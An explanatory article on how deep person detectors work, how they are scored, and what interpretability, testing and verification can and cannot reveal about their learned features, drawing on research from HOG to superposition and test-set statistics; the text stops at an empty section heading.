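# What Can Be Known About the Features a Deep Person Detector Has Learned: Interpretability, Testing and Verification

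## How a person detector works and how it is scored

A person detector is a computer program that draws a rectangular box around each person in an image. Driver-assistance systems, robots and surveillance cameras use such programs. Most are now deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers using photographs in which people have already drawn the boxes. Nobody programs the network to look for heads, legs or an upright outline. It may have learned to rely on these, or on pavements and bicycles, and the parameters have no labels showing which. Researchers try to find out what a trained detector responds to, and when it will fail, by testing it, examining its inner workings and proving mathematical statements about it.

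### From pixels to boxes

Take a street photograph, 640 pixels wide and 640 high, in which a woman in a dark coat crosses in front of a white van. The detector receives it as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer of the network slides small filters across this grid. A filter is a table of weights, often 3 × 3 for each colour. At every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values under them, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative result by zero. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, give the general formula, which in simplified notation is

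v = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ),

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the bias. The replacement of negatives by zero looks trivial, but without it (or something like it) any stack of layers would collapse into one big weighted sum.

Suppose the image is greyscale and a 3 × 3 filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right, with no bias. On a blank part of the van, the products cancel and the result is 0. Where the coat (brightness 0.2) meets the van to its right (0.9), the result is 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.2 = 2.1. On the other side of the woman, where the van is on the left and the coat on the right, the sum is −2.1, which is then set to zero. So this filter detects vertical edges with the dark side on the left. A person chose the nine numbers in this example, but in a trained detector they are set by training.

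Running one filter over the whole image produces a grid called a feature map. The filter and its map make up one channel, or unit, of the layer. The next layer takes all the previous layer's maps as input, so the number of weights grows quickly. In a layer with 3 × 3 filters that receives 256 maps and produces 256, each unit needs 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 weights, and the layer has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824, not counting biases. A unit may not correspond to anything people can name, because a network can store more features than it has units (superposition).

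As the image passes through the layers, the maps get coarser and more numerous, a pattern that the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes for the first detector of the YOLO family. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent member of that family, which it calls the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. It has a backbone that extracts features, a neck that combines coarse maps with fine ones, and a head that turns the result into boxes. For a 640-pixel image, the head works on grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 positions, 8,400 in all. At each position it predicts a candidate box, with four numbers for the rectangle and one score for each class of object. COCO, the collection of annotated photographs on which most general detectors are benchmarked, has 80 classes, including "person". The raw output for our street is therefore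 8,400 × 84 = 705,600 numbers. The smallest YOLO26 model has 2.4 million parameters and the largest has 55.7 million.

Not every detector has this exact output. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, worked with two older designs that recur in the research literature. YOLOv3 also gives each candidate box an objectness score, the estimated probability that the box contains an object of any class. Faster R-CNN works in two stages, first proposing regions of the image and then classifying each one, and its final output has no objectness score.

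Two clean-up steps reduce thousands of candidate boxes to a handful. The program first discards every candidate whose score falls below a confidence threshold set by the engineer. Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same person, so the program then removes duplicates. The standard measure of overlap for this step is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. For example, if two boxes each measure 100 × 200 pixels and one is shifted sideways by 20, they share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 16,000 = 24,000, so their IoU is 0.67.

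Removing duplicate boxes is called non-maximum suppression. The program keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than some limit, often an IoU of 0.5, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box remaining. With that limit, it deletes one of the two boxes in the example. This is right if both boxes belong to one woman, but if they belong to two people, one half hidden behind the other, the program has deleted a correct detection. Studying the network's learned features would not explain this miss, because ordinary code caused it. YOLO26 can skip this step by using a second head trained to produce a single box per object, though this is slightly less accurate.

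### What training does

During training, a rule matches candidates to annotated people. In YOLO26, candidates centred inside a person's annotated box are eligible, and one head assigns up to ten of them to each person while the other assigns one. The program then computes a loss, a single number that grows as the scores and coordinates of those candidates depart from the annotation. It uses calculus to find the direction in which a tiny change to each parameter would lower the loss, moves every parameter slightly in that direction, and repeats the process with the next batch of photographs. Jocher and colleagues ran 150 passes through the large Objects365 collection, then between 40 and 245 passes through COCO, depending on the size of the network.

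The loss compares predicted boxes with annotated boxes, regardless of how the network arrives at its predictions, so the network can learn any regularity in the photographs that helps to place a box. Small technical choices can also affect what it learns. For example, a person less than 8 pixels wide may contain no candidate centre, and under the older assignment rule such a person contributed nothing to training. Jocher and colleagues fixed this by treating the narrow side as 16 pixels long during assignment.

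### Scoring the boxes

Researchers score a detector by running it on annotated photographs that it was not trained on. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual rules for pedestrian detectors in cars. A detection is correct if its IoU with an annotated box exceeds 0.5. This allows a sideways error of 33 pixels for a box 100 pixels wide, and 8 pixels for a distant person whose box is 25 pixels wide. Each person can be matched only once, so a second box on the same person counts as an error.

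Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of annotated people that it finds, and the miss rate is 1 minus recall. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) presents a small detector meant for crowds and reports a precision of 79.7% and a recall of 52.9% on CityPersons, a set of urban street images. About one in five of the detector's boxes was therefore wrong, and it missed nearly half of the annotated people.

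A detector's miss rate depends heavily on the confidence threshold. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports the miss rate of the pedestrian detector ALFNet at four thresholds, with the same network and parameters each time: 7.17% at 0, 34.11% at 0.25, 43.94% at 0.50 and 60.62% at 0.75. A miss rate is therefore of little use unless the threshold and the number of false alarms are reported with it.

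Average precision, or AP, gets round this by covering all thresholds at once. Imagine four annotated people and five boxes, ranked from the most to the least confident:

| Box | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each correct box adds a strip 0.25 wide, so the area is 0.25 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75) = 0.69. The detector misses the fourth person, who therefore adds nothing. COCO's main score averages AP over all 80 classes and over ten IoU requirements, from 0.50 to 0.95. The YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100. Programs differ in how they draw the curve between the points, and *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* (2026) warns that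 scores are comparable only when the images and the settings are identical.

Researchers often score pedestrian detectors by log-average miss rate instead, where lower is better. The evaluator adjusts the threshold to meet nine limits on false alarms, from 0.01 to one per image, and takes the geometric mean of the miss rates at those limits. The detectors that Feifel and colleagues list score between 8.7% and 11.0% on the "reasonable" part of CityPersons, which leaves out anyone shorter than 50 pixels or less than 65% visible.

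All these scores are based on counts of errors. The detector can miss a person, place a box badly, or raise a false alarm where nobody is. A badly placed box counts as two errors. If its IoU is 0.4, for example, the person counts as missed and the box counts as a false alarm. Rajaram, Ohn-Bar and Trivedi (2015), in *An Exploration of Why and When Pedestrian Detection Fails*, identified these cases by checking which missed people would have counted as found if the required overlap were 20% instead of 50%. They attributed most of the other misses to people being partly hidden or very small.

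Feifel and colleagues divide the errors more finely, with driving in mind. A false box may have the right centre but the wrong size, lie close to a real person without matching, or be unrelated to any person. They call the unrelated boxes "ghost detections" and consider them the most disruptive, since a car might brake for them. They also separate out misses of clearly visible people within about 22 metres, which they calculate is the distance a car needs to make an automatic emergency stop from 30 km/h.

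### When people designed the features

Rajaram and colleagues studied a detector from before deep learning became dominant and noticed that its most confident false alarms shared strong horizontal gradients, that is, sharp changes of brightness. Engineers had designed the inputs to the decision in detectors of that generation, so one could at least say what those inputs meant.

*Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) presents the best-known design, usually called HOG. It describes a window of 64 × 128 pixels by its edges. For each pixel, the program computes how steeply the brightness changes and in which direction. It divides the window into cells of 8 × 8 pixels and, for each cell, adds up the changes in each of nine directions, with steeper changes counting for more. Groups of 2 × 2 cells form blocks that overlap by half, 7 across and 15 down. That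 makes 105 blocks with 4 × 9 = 36 numbers each, or 3,780 numbers for the window. Each number has a plain meaning, such as how much near-vertical edge there is at the left shoulder. Training only finds one weight for each number, and the program uses the weighted sum to classify the window as person or background. The single convolutional layer counted above has 156 times as many weights, and its inputs are not defined in this way.

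HOG detectors nevertheless made errors that their builders could not foresee. *HOGgles* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2013) examined high-scoring false alarms from the deformable parts model, a leading detector of the time that also used HOG features. The model had detected a car in sea water, chairs in buses and people in cherries, and looking at the photographs did not reveal why.

To find one, Vondrick and colleagues turned the features back into pictures. Many different images share the same HOG description, so the reversal can only be approximate. They used about a million training samples to build two matched dictionaries of about a thousand entries each, one of small image patches and one of the corresponding HOG patterns. The program rebuilds a given HOG description from a few entries of the HOG dictionary, then assembles a picture from the matching image patches. In these pictures,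 the sea water looked like a car, and the false detections of people looked like people. HOG ignores overall lighting and amplifies faint edges, so what remains of a scene can resemble something else. The picture rebuilt from a photograph of a man in a dark room showed a wall, a lamp post and a chair that a human viewer could not make out in the original.

The study also tested how well people could read the diagrams of small line segments that researchers used to inspect HOG. Online participants sorted the diagrams into 20 categories and got 19% right. Doctoral students in computer vision at MIT got only 23% right, even though they knew how HOG worked. With the rebuilt pictures, the online participants got 38% right.

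Vondrick and colleagues concluded that the features caused these false alarms, so more data or a better learning algorithm would probably not remove them. Their evidence is strongest for chairs. People who judged windows from the rebuilt pictures reached an AP of 0.63, against 0.96 from the original photographs, so HOG had discarded much of the information they needed. The study has no such comparison for the person class, where people working from the rebuilt pictures did worse than the detector (0.69 against 0.79). The researchers suggest this may be because humans readily imagine people in abstract drawings. Some caution is also needed because the method assembles its pictures from patches of real photographs, which may make a false alarm look more like a true object than the HOG numbers justify.

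A later version of the work, *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), applied the method to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a deep network that classifies whole images and does not draw boxes. The pictures were blurred but kept rough shapes and colours. The analysis of false alarms still covered only HOG. Detectors commonly take their backbones from image classifiers, so the technique could in principle be applied to them too, but the finding about cherries and sea water was made using HOG.

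### Testing, interpretability and verification

One way to learn how often the detector that found people in cherries makes such mistakes is to run it on many images and count them. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) point out in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that finding n inputs that cause a failure proves that there are at least n, while a guarantee would need to show that there are at most n. Of the 44 detectors that Feifel and colleagues trained, 37 missed none of the 348 clearly visible nearby people in the test images when the confidence threshold was very low, but this does not guarantee that they would detect other such people.

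A failure count does not explain why the detector put a box on the cherries. Interpretability is the study of how a network arrives at its outputs, and the pictures rebuilt by Vondrick and colleagues are an early example. A good explanation may help identify other images that will cause the same error, but it does not by itself show how many there are.

Verification is meant to establish whether the detector can fail at all within stated limits. Huang and colleagues count a method as verification only if it gives a provable guarantee. In the strictest form, the method either confirms that a property holds or returns a counterexample. For the street photograph, the property might be that the detector still draws a box around the woman as long as no colour value changes by more than 2 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The image has 1,228,800 such values, and nearly all of them can take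 five settings within that limit, so the number of permitted images has more than 800,000 digits. That is too many to test, but a proof can cover them all. If the woman takes another step, the new photograph almost certainly falls outside this set, and the proof doesn't apply to it.

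## Why millions of parameters resist explanation

Anyone who has a trained detector's file can read every parameter in it. The smallest YOLO26 model has 2.4 million parameters, and an engineer can use them to recompute every intermediate value between a street photograph and the box the model draws around a woman in it. Some companies keep their parameters private, but even their own engineers cannot tell from the file whether the box depends on her outline, her coat or the pavement under her feet.

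The usual argument that a detector's parameters do not explain it has three premises. A single weight has no meaning on its own. Learned features do not map one-to-one onto units, so a unit often has no single meaning either. The layers compose non-linearly, so correct descriptions of the parts do not add up to a description of the whole. Most of the evidence on these points comes from image classifiers, not detectors.

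### Different weights, same function

The edge filter applied to the street photograph gave 2.1 where the dark coat met the white van. The +1s in its right column help to detect an edge only because of the −1s opposite them. In a filter with +1 in all nine places, the same +1s would help to measure brightness.

The size of a weight is arbitrary too. Suppose a unit in the next layer multiplies the filter's output by 0.5, so that the edge contributes 2.1 × 0.5 = 1.05. Now multiply the filter's nine weights by 10 and divide the 0.5 by 10. The filter gives 21, the next unit multiplies this by 0.05, and the contribution is again 1.05. The same cancellation happens on every image. It relies on a property of ReLU (rectified linear unit), the usual name for the step that replaces negative results by zero. For any number a greater than 0,

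ReLU(a·wx) / a = ReLU(wx),

because multiplying by a positive number never changes which results are negative. A negative a would not work: it would turn the 2.1 into a negative number, and ReLU would erase the edge. If the filter has a bias, the engineer has to multiply that by a as well.

The order of the channels carries no information either. An engineer can swap channels 17 and 203 of a layer, as long as the next layer's weights for those channels are swapped too. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) formally defines both swapping and rescaling, and shows that networks differing only in these ways compute the same function. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) notes that channels of convolutional networks can be swapped in the same way. A layer with 256 channels has 256 × 255 × … × 1 possible orders, a number with 507 digits,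 and each channel also has its own free scale factor. So many parameter settings compute the same function that *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) uses this overlap to tighten mathematical limits on how complex a network can be.

This is algebra, so it holds for detectors as well as classifiers, with two qualifications. Where a network adds one layer's maps to those of a later layer, both layers must keep their maps in the same order. The rescaling depends on ReLU, so it may not hold in this exact form for a detector that uses a smoother function instead.

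Someone who looks at all nine of a filter's weights together can still recognise an edge filter despite the symmetries. Rescaling multiplies the weights by the same positive factor, which preserves their signs and proportions, and reordering moves whole channels without altering them. The 2021 paper on identifiability investigates when a network's function determines everything about its parameters except their scaling and order. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) belongs to the same line of research, though it also cites work that found further redundancies in two-layer networks.

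Explaining a feature means reading a pattern of weights. This is easy in the first layer, because the inputs are colours. In deeper layers, a weight connects one unit to another, and its role depends on what those units respond to.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined the units of InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Many of the units responded to something people could name, such as a curve or a dog's head. But one unit responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The researchers checked whether these had something subtle in common by using feature visualisation, which synthesises images that activate a unit strongly. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

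They also found mixing between one layer and the next. A unit in the middle of the network detected cars from wheels low in its field of view and car windows higher up. The weights to the next layer spread this car feature over several units that mostly responded to dogs, leaving no separate car unit there. Because the network already had a clean car unit, the mixing did not come from a failure to tell cars from dogs.

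The explanation Olah and colleagues proposed is superposition. A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has only two units, and the network must store three features in them. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a feature by adding its direction to the two units' values. The next layer reads the feature back by taking the inner product of the stored values with that direction, which means multiplying the first numbers together, multiplying the second numbers together and adding the results. The inner product of any direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

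If only feature 1 is active, the units hold (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU replaces the negative readings with zero, which leaves 1, 0 and 0, exactly as if each feature had its own unit. If features 1 and 2 are both active at full strength, the units hold (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each active feature reads at half its strength. If feature 2 is only half as strong as feature 1, its reading drops to zero even though it is active. If all three are active at full strength, their directions cancel and the units hold (0, 0), the same values as for an empty image, so later layers cannot separate the two cases.

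Neither unit in this example corresponds to a single feature. The first unit's value changes when any of the three features is present, and a value of 0.5 could come from feature 1 at half strength or from features 1 and 2 together. Someone who inspected only this unit would conclude that it responds to unrelated things.

The arrangement works well when features rarely occur together. If each of the three is present in one image in ten, independently of the others, two or more coincide in 2.8% of images. If each is present in half of all images, two or more coincide in 50%. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this by training tiny networks to pass five artificial features through two numbers and recover them. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was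 absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers have far more room. A space with n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions it can hold that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what this implies for real networks. Their features were artificial and their networks tiny. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) offers a way to measure superposition in trained networks. The method estimates how many units a layer would need to carry its features without loss, and counts any excess over the layer's actual number of units as superposition. The estimate relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as features,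 so it can only be as good as the features that network finds.

For a person detector, it matters which features share units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, calls rare features natural candidates for sharing and suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. In the toy networks, however, a feature's importance was its weight in the loss, and a detector's loss has no term for safety. A feature that helps to find people in wheelchairs may matter a great deal to a car's designers, but if few training photographs contain wheelchairs, one would expect it to share units. No experiment described here tested this in a detector. InceptionV1 was trained on ImageNet photographs, which mostly have one main subject. A street photograph can easily contain both a dog and a car, so a detector may tolerate less sharing of this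 kind.

Superposition also makes weights harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections.

### Parts that do not add up

ReLU makes each pixel's influence on each output depend on the rest of the image, whereas without ReLU that influence would be fixed. Where the coat meets the van to its right, brightening one van pixel by 0.1 raises the edge filter's output by 0.1. On the woman's other side, where the sum is −2.1 before ReLU, the same change leaves the output at zero. At a single position in a layer with 256 units, the units can be on or off in 2²⁵⁶ combinations, about 10⁷⁷, though many may never occur. Each combination gives the pixels a different set of influences.

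This can reverse the role of a feature from one image to the next. Suppose L and R measure the evidence for a dog's head facing left and one facing right, each either 0 or 1, and a small circuit computes

ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L).

The output is 1 if the image contains evidence for a left-facing head (L) or a right-facing head (R), but not both, and 0 otherwise. Adding L raises the output from 0 to 1 when R is absent, but lowers it from 1 to 0 when R is present. Anyone who studied only an image without R and concluded that L raises the output would be wrong about an image with R.

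Olah and colleagues found something similar in InceptionV1, which has two mirrored pathways for detecting dog heads, one for each direction the head can face. The pathways suppress each other over several layers before they join in units that respond to both directions. The researchers could describe this circuit, and the formula above fits on one line, so non-linearity alone does not make a network incomprehensible. A few parts that interact non-linearly can be understood if one knows what the parts are. Networks become hard to explain when they have millions of interactions, many of which may be by-products of superposition.

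Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied these by-products in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. The example with three features and two units has nine connections between the stored features and the readings. Three link a feature to its own reading with a strength of 1. The other six link a feature to another feature's reading with a strength of −0.5 and serve no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly call such connections interference weights. They trained two toy networks, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starts. The useful connections were similar in both networks, but the interference weights differed.

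In a more elaborate toy network, the useful and accidental connections overlapped in size, so an analyst could not separate them by keeping only the large ones. The accidental connections can't be ignored either, because they affect the output, and one hypothesis is that they help to cause errors on images that someone has deliberately altered slightly. The note suggests that interference weights may be the main obstacle between explaining a network's behaviour on one example and explaining it in general. The note is informal and written mainly with language models in mind, and its claims are meant to be held with low confidence, but it gives a definite mechanism for a premise that people often state only vaguely.

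### Is size the cause?

A larger network has more to explain, but its individual units might be clearer if superposition comes from a shortage of units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this idea in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, along with the possibility that networks trained on more data make more human-like decisions and so become easier to understand.

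Researchers chose nine image classifiers, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet images and others on 400 million images collected from the web. The researchers picked units at random, about 84 per network and 767 in all, and recruited online workers to identify what each unit responded to.

In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. Two new images then appeared, one from each end of the range, and the participant had to pick the strongly activating one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of those responses passed the checks for attention and care. Thirty people judged each unit.

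Participants were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks when the examples were photographs. Most differences between networks were too small to be statistically significant. Participants did slightly worse with the newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers (ViTs), than with GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The networks' accuracy at classifying ImageNet images ranged from about 60% to 85%, and units in the more accurate networks were no easier to understand. Synthetic images from feature visualisation helped participants less than photographs did in every network where the researchers tried them.

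In these trials the new images came from the extremes of each unit's range. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme images, at the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation. Scores fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic examples they were close to chance. An image at the 99th percentile still activates a unit more strongly than all but about 12,800 of the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set, so people had trouble predicting even strong responses. The units that people understood best with the most extreme images were not reliably easy to understand with less extreme ones. Most images a detector processes are extreme for hardly any of its units, so 80% probably overstates how well people would understand what those units do in practice.

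Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another reason to lower the figure. They repeated the two-choice task for two of the networks but replaced the nine strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, from which participants could learn almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have been guessing, but they still got 60.0% right for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out whichever image resembled the weak examples. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the 2023 results, at 83% against 80%, but the order reverses when these baselines are subtracted, leaving 27 points for the transformer and 23 for ResNet-50. Small differences in the 2023 ranking are therefore unreliable.

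Colin and colleagues then ran a different test on six vision transformers. They used sparse autoencoders to replace the units with features, each meant to have one meaning. Participants saw examples of a feature and either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image, or described it in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

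| Network | Training | Clicking score (chance = 50) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 3.38 |

The last five networks are about the same size, yet their scores differ by up to 15 points. The smaller ViT-S scores below the larger ViT-B trained in the same way. Both results count against size as the main cause of the difficulty. The best predictor of the scores was how tightly a feature's activity concentrates in one part of the image, which the training method influences. DINOv2's features gave people the most confidence but had the lowest clicking score, so impressions can mislead. Colin and colleagues also report no significant correlation between interpretability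 and performance on three vision tasks, but this finding is weak because, with six networks, only a very strong correlation would have been significant.

Some evidence does suggest that larger networks have clearer units. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measured each unit's clarity automatically, using another network to score how similar the images that activate the unit most are. By this measure, classifiers with more units per layer and higher accuracy tended to have more units with a single meaning, while the older VGG-16 had several with more than one role. This conflicts with the 2023 experiment, but the measure uses only each unit's strongest images, which also made units look clear to people. The comparison also doesn't show that having more parameters makes units clearer, since VGG-16 has about 138 million and ResNet-50 about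 26 million.

The number of units may matter more than the number of weights. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) spreads a fixed number of weights over more units and reports less interference between features and better performance. Shrinking the whole network doesn't remove interference. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) found it worth reducing in small networks designed for efficiency, but warns that removing it completely would reduce performance too much.

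Larger networks still take more work to explain. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and about $25,000, and that would only show how well people can predict each unit's behavior. Shrinking a network can make it easier to study. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* describes a network of 60 million parameters that predicted the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. Researchers compressed it to about 12,000 parameters with comparable accuracy, and could then study how the small version worked. A person detector may not shrink nearly as far, because finding people in any street is a much broader task than predicting the responses of neurons in one area of the brain.

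### An algorithm read from the weights

The best evidence that parameters can be read comes from InceptionV1. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then built a network by hand that does the same thing.

These ten units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues had already tested them in several ways, for example by rotating a photograph that activated one of the units. As the photograph turned, that unit's response faded and the unit for the next orientation began to respond.

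The weights show how such a unit works. Its main inputs are units in earlier layers that detect straight lines and shorter, cruder curves. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects an early curve unit to a later one of the same orientation. The positive weights lie along a curve, and those around them are near zero or slightly negative, so the later unit responds strongly when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. Early units with the opposite orientation have negative weights, so a curve bending the other way suppresses the response. The pattern rotates a little from each of the ten units in the family to the next, so someone who understands one unit largely understands the others.

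Cammarata and colleagues then set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following this account instead of copying the trained weights. The artificial units responded to synthetic curves of various radii and orientations much as the trained ones did. This is a demanding test because a vague or mistaken account would probably not have produced a working copy.

The circuit has roughly 50,000 parameters, less than 1% of the 6.8 million in InceptionV1, and its ten final units are about one in 700 of the network's units. It was also a favourable case. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article, explains that curves were chosen because detecting them is only a modest step beyond detecting edges, which researchers already agreed that networks do, and because artificial test images of curves are easy to draw. Nobody can draw a simple set of test images that covers every way a person may look,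 and a unit for people need not belong to a family of rotated copies, as the curve units do.

Even the explanation of the curve detectors is incomplete. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they did not understand, and acknowledge that the curve units might occasionally respond to something other than curves. The hand-built version was less tolerant of different colours and textures than the original. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors at orientations that the study of single units had missed. These detectors were spread over several units, so superposition had hidden part of the best-understood family in the network.

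The success refutes the strong form of the argument. People can read weights and follow a non-linear computation through several layers if the units are clear and they have enough time. Olah and colleagues estimated that they had spent thousands of hours studying individual units, and said they had still only begun to understand one vision model.

### How much of a network one category needs

If each category used only a small part of the network, an analyst studying how it detects people could ignore the rest. Researchers have looked for such parts by pruning, which means setting weights to zero and checking whether the output is preserved. Andrade and Konkle (2025) did this for all 1,000 categories of the classifier AlexNet in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, extending a method from *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle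 and Alvarez, 2022).

For each category, the method uses a few sample images to estimate how much every weight contributes to the category's output. It removes the weights with the lowest estimates until accuracy on a separate set of images falls below a chosen limit. The remaining weights form the circuit for that category. Andrade and Konkle tested each circuit on 30 new images per category, replacing the full network's score for that category with the circuit's. On average, they could remove 45.3% of the weights, and accuracy fell from 52.3% to 47.5%.

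Andrade and Konkle call these circuits surprisingly sparse, but on average each circuit keeps more than half of the weights. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters, so if the average applies to all of them, the circuit for one category would have more than 30 million. Andrade and Konkle also measured the overlap between each pair of circuits by intersection over union, applied here to sets of weights instead of boxes. Some pairs were quite distinct, but most were highly similar, so the circuits are not separate modules. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a related study, reports overlaps from under 1% to over 99%.

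The weights that pruning removes may also matter more than average accuracy suggests. The circuits lost about one in eleven of the correct answers, and the study does not describe which ones. If those mostly involved unusual views, a pruned circuit would be a poor guide to the failures a safety engineer most wants to understand. The related study also suggests that the full network needs inhibition to settle conflicts between pathways, which an analyst could miss by looking at one category's circuit in isolation.

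The reduction might be even smaller for detectors. A detector trained on COCO's 80 classes could have weights that matter for giraffes but hardly at all for people. One trained only on pedestrians has no weights for other classes to remove, and it needs some of its weights to place the edges of the box, which AlexNet doesn't do.

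## What an annotated test set shows and what it misses

Since reading a detector's parameters explains little of its behaviour, engineers judge it mainly by its score on an annotated test set. Suppose it misses 57 of the 1,000 people in the set, or 5.7%. This is a reliable estimate of the miss rate once the detector is in a car only if the 1,000 people resemble the ones the car will meet, and even then it is only an average.

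### What the score estimates

A test set comes from some source of images, such as one camera on a car driving around a few cities in summer. Let p be the probability that the detector, at a fixed confidence threshold, misses a person picked at random from that source. If the detector misses k of n people picked independently from it, k/n estimates p and typically differs from it by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For 57 misses among 1,000 people, the estimate is 5.7% and the typical difference is 0.7 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that difference, so p probably lies between 4.3% and 7.1%. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

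This formula breaks down if the detector misses nobody, because it then gives a margin of zero. One can instead ask how high p could be before a clean result would be surprising. The chance of missing none of n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for medical trials in which no patient is harmed. The result is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a series of operations without complications.

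If a detector misses none of 3,000 independent people, we can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 0.1%. With 30 people, the same result only puts the rate below about 10%. To support a miss rate below one in a million, the detector would have to miss none of three million people.

The rule also applies to the 37 of 44 detectors that missed none of the 348 nearby people in the tests by Feifel and colleagues. Each has an upper limit of 0.86% on its miss rate, if the people count as independent. But if all 44 had a true miss rate of 0.86%, we would still expect about two to miss no one by chance. The limit is therefore less reliable when an engineer tests many detectors and then picks one with no misses.

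### Eleven pictures of the same person

Frames from one video are not independent. The widely used Caltech dataset comes from ten hours of video recorded from a car in Los Angeles. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) reports that it has 13,674 annotations of people but only 1,273 different people, so each appears about 11 times on average. A detector that misses a man in one frame will probably miss him a fraction of a second later, for the same reason.

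If a detector missed nobody in a test set like this, treating all 13,674 annotations as independent would give an upper limit of 0.02% on its miss rate. Counting each person once would give 0.24%. Even the higher figure is optimistic for streets in general, because the same camera filmed everyone in the same city.

The miss rate per image does not show how often a car would fail to notice a pedestrian altogether. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) points out that a car sees the same pedestrian in several images as it approaches, and so has several chances to detect them. If a detector missed a woman in 20% of frames, independently each time, it would miss her in ten frames running about once in ten million encounters. If it missed her because of her coat, it might miss one woman in five in all ten frames, with the same 20% miss rate per image.

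### How an average hides a group

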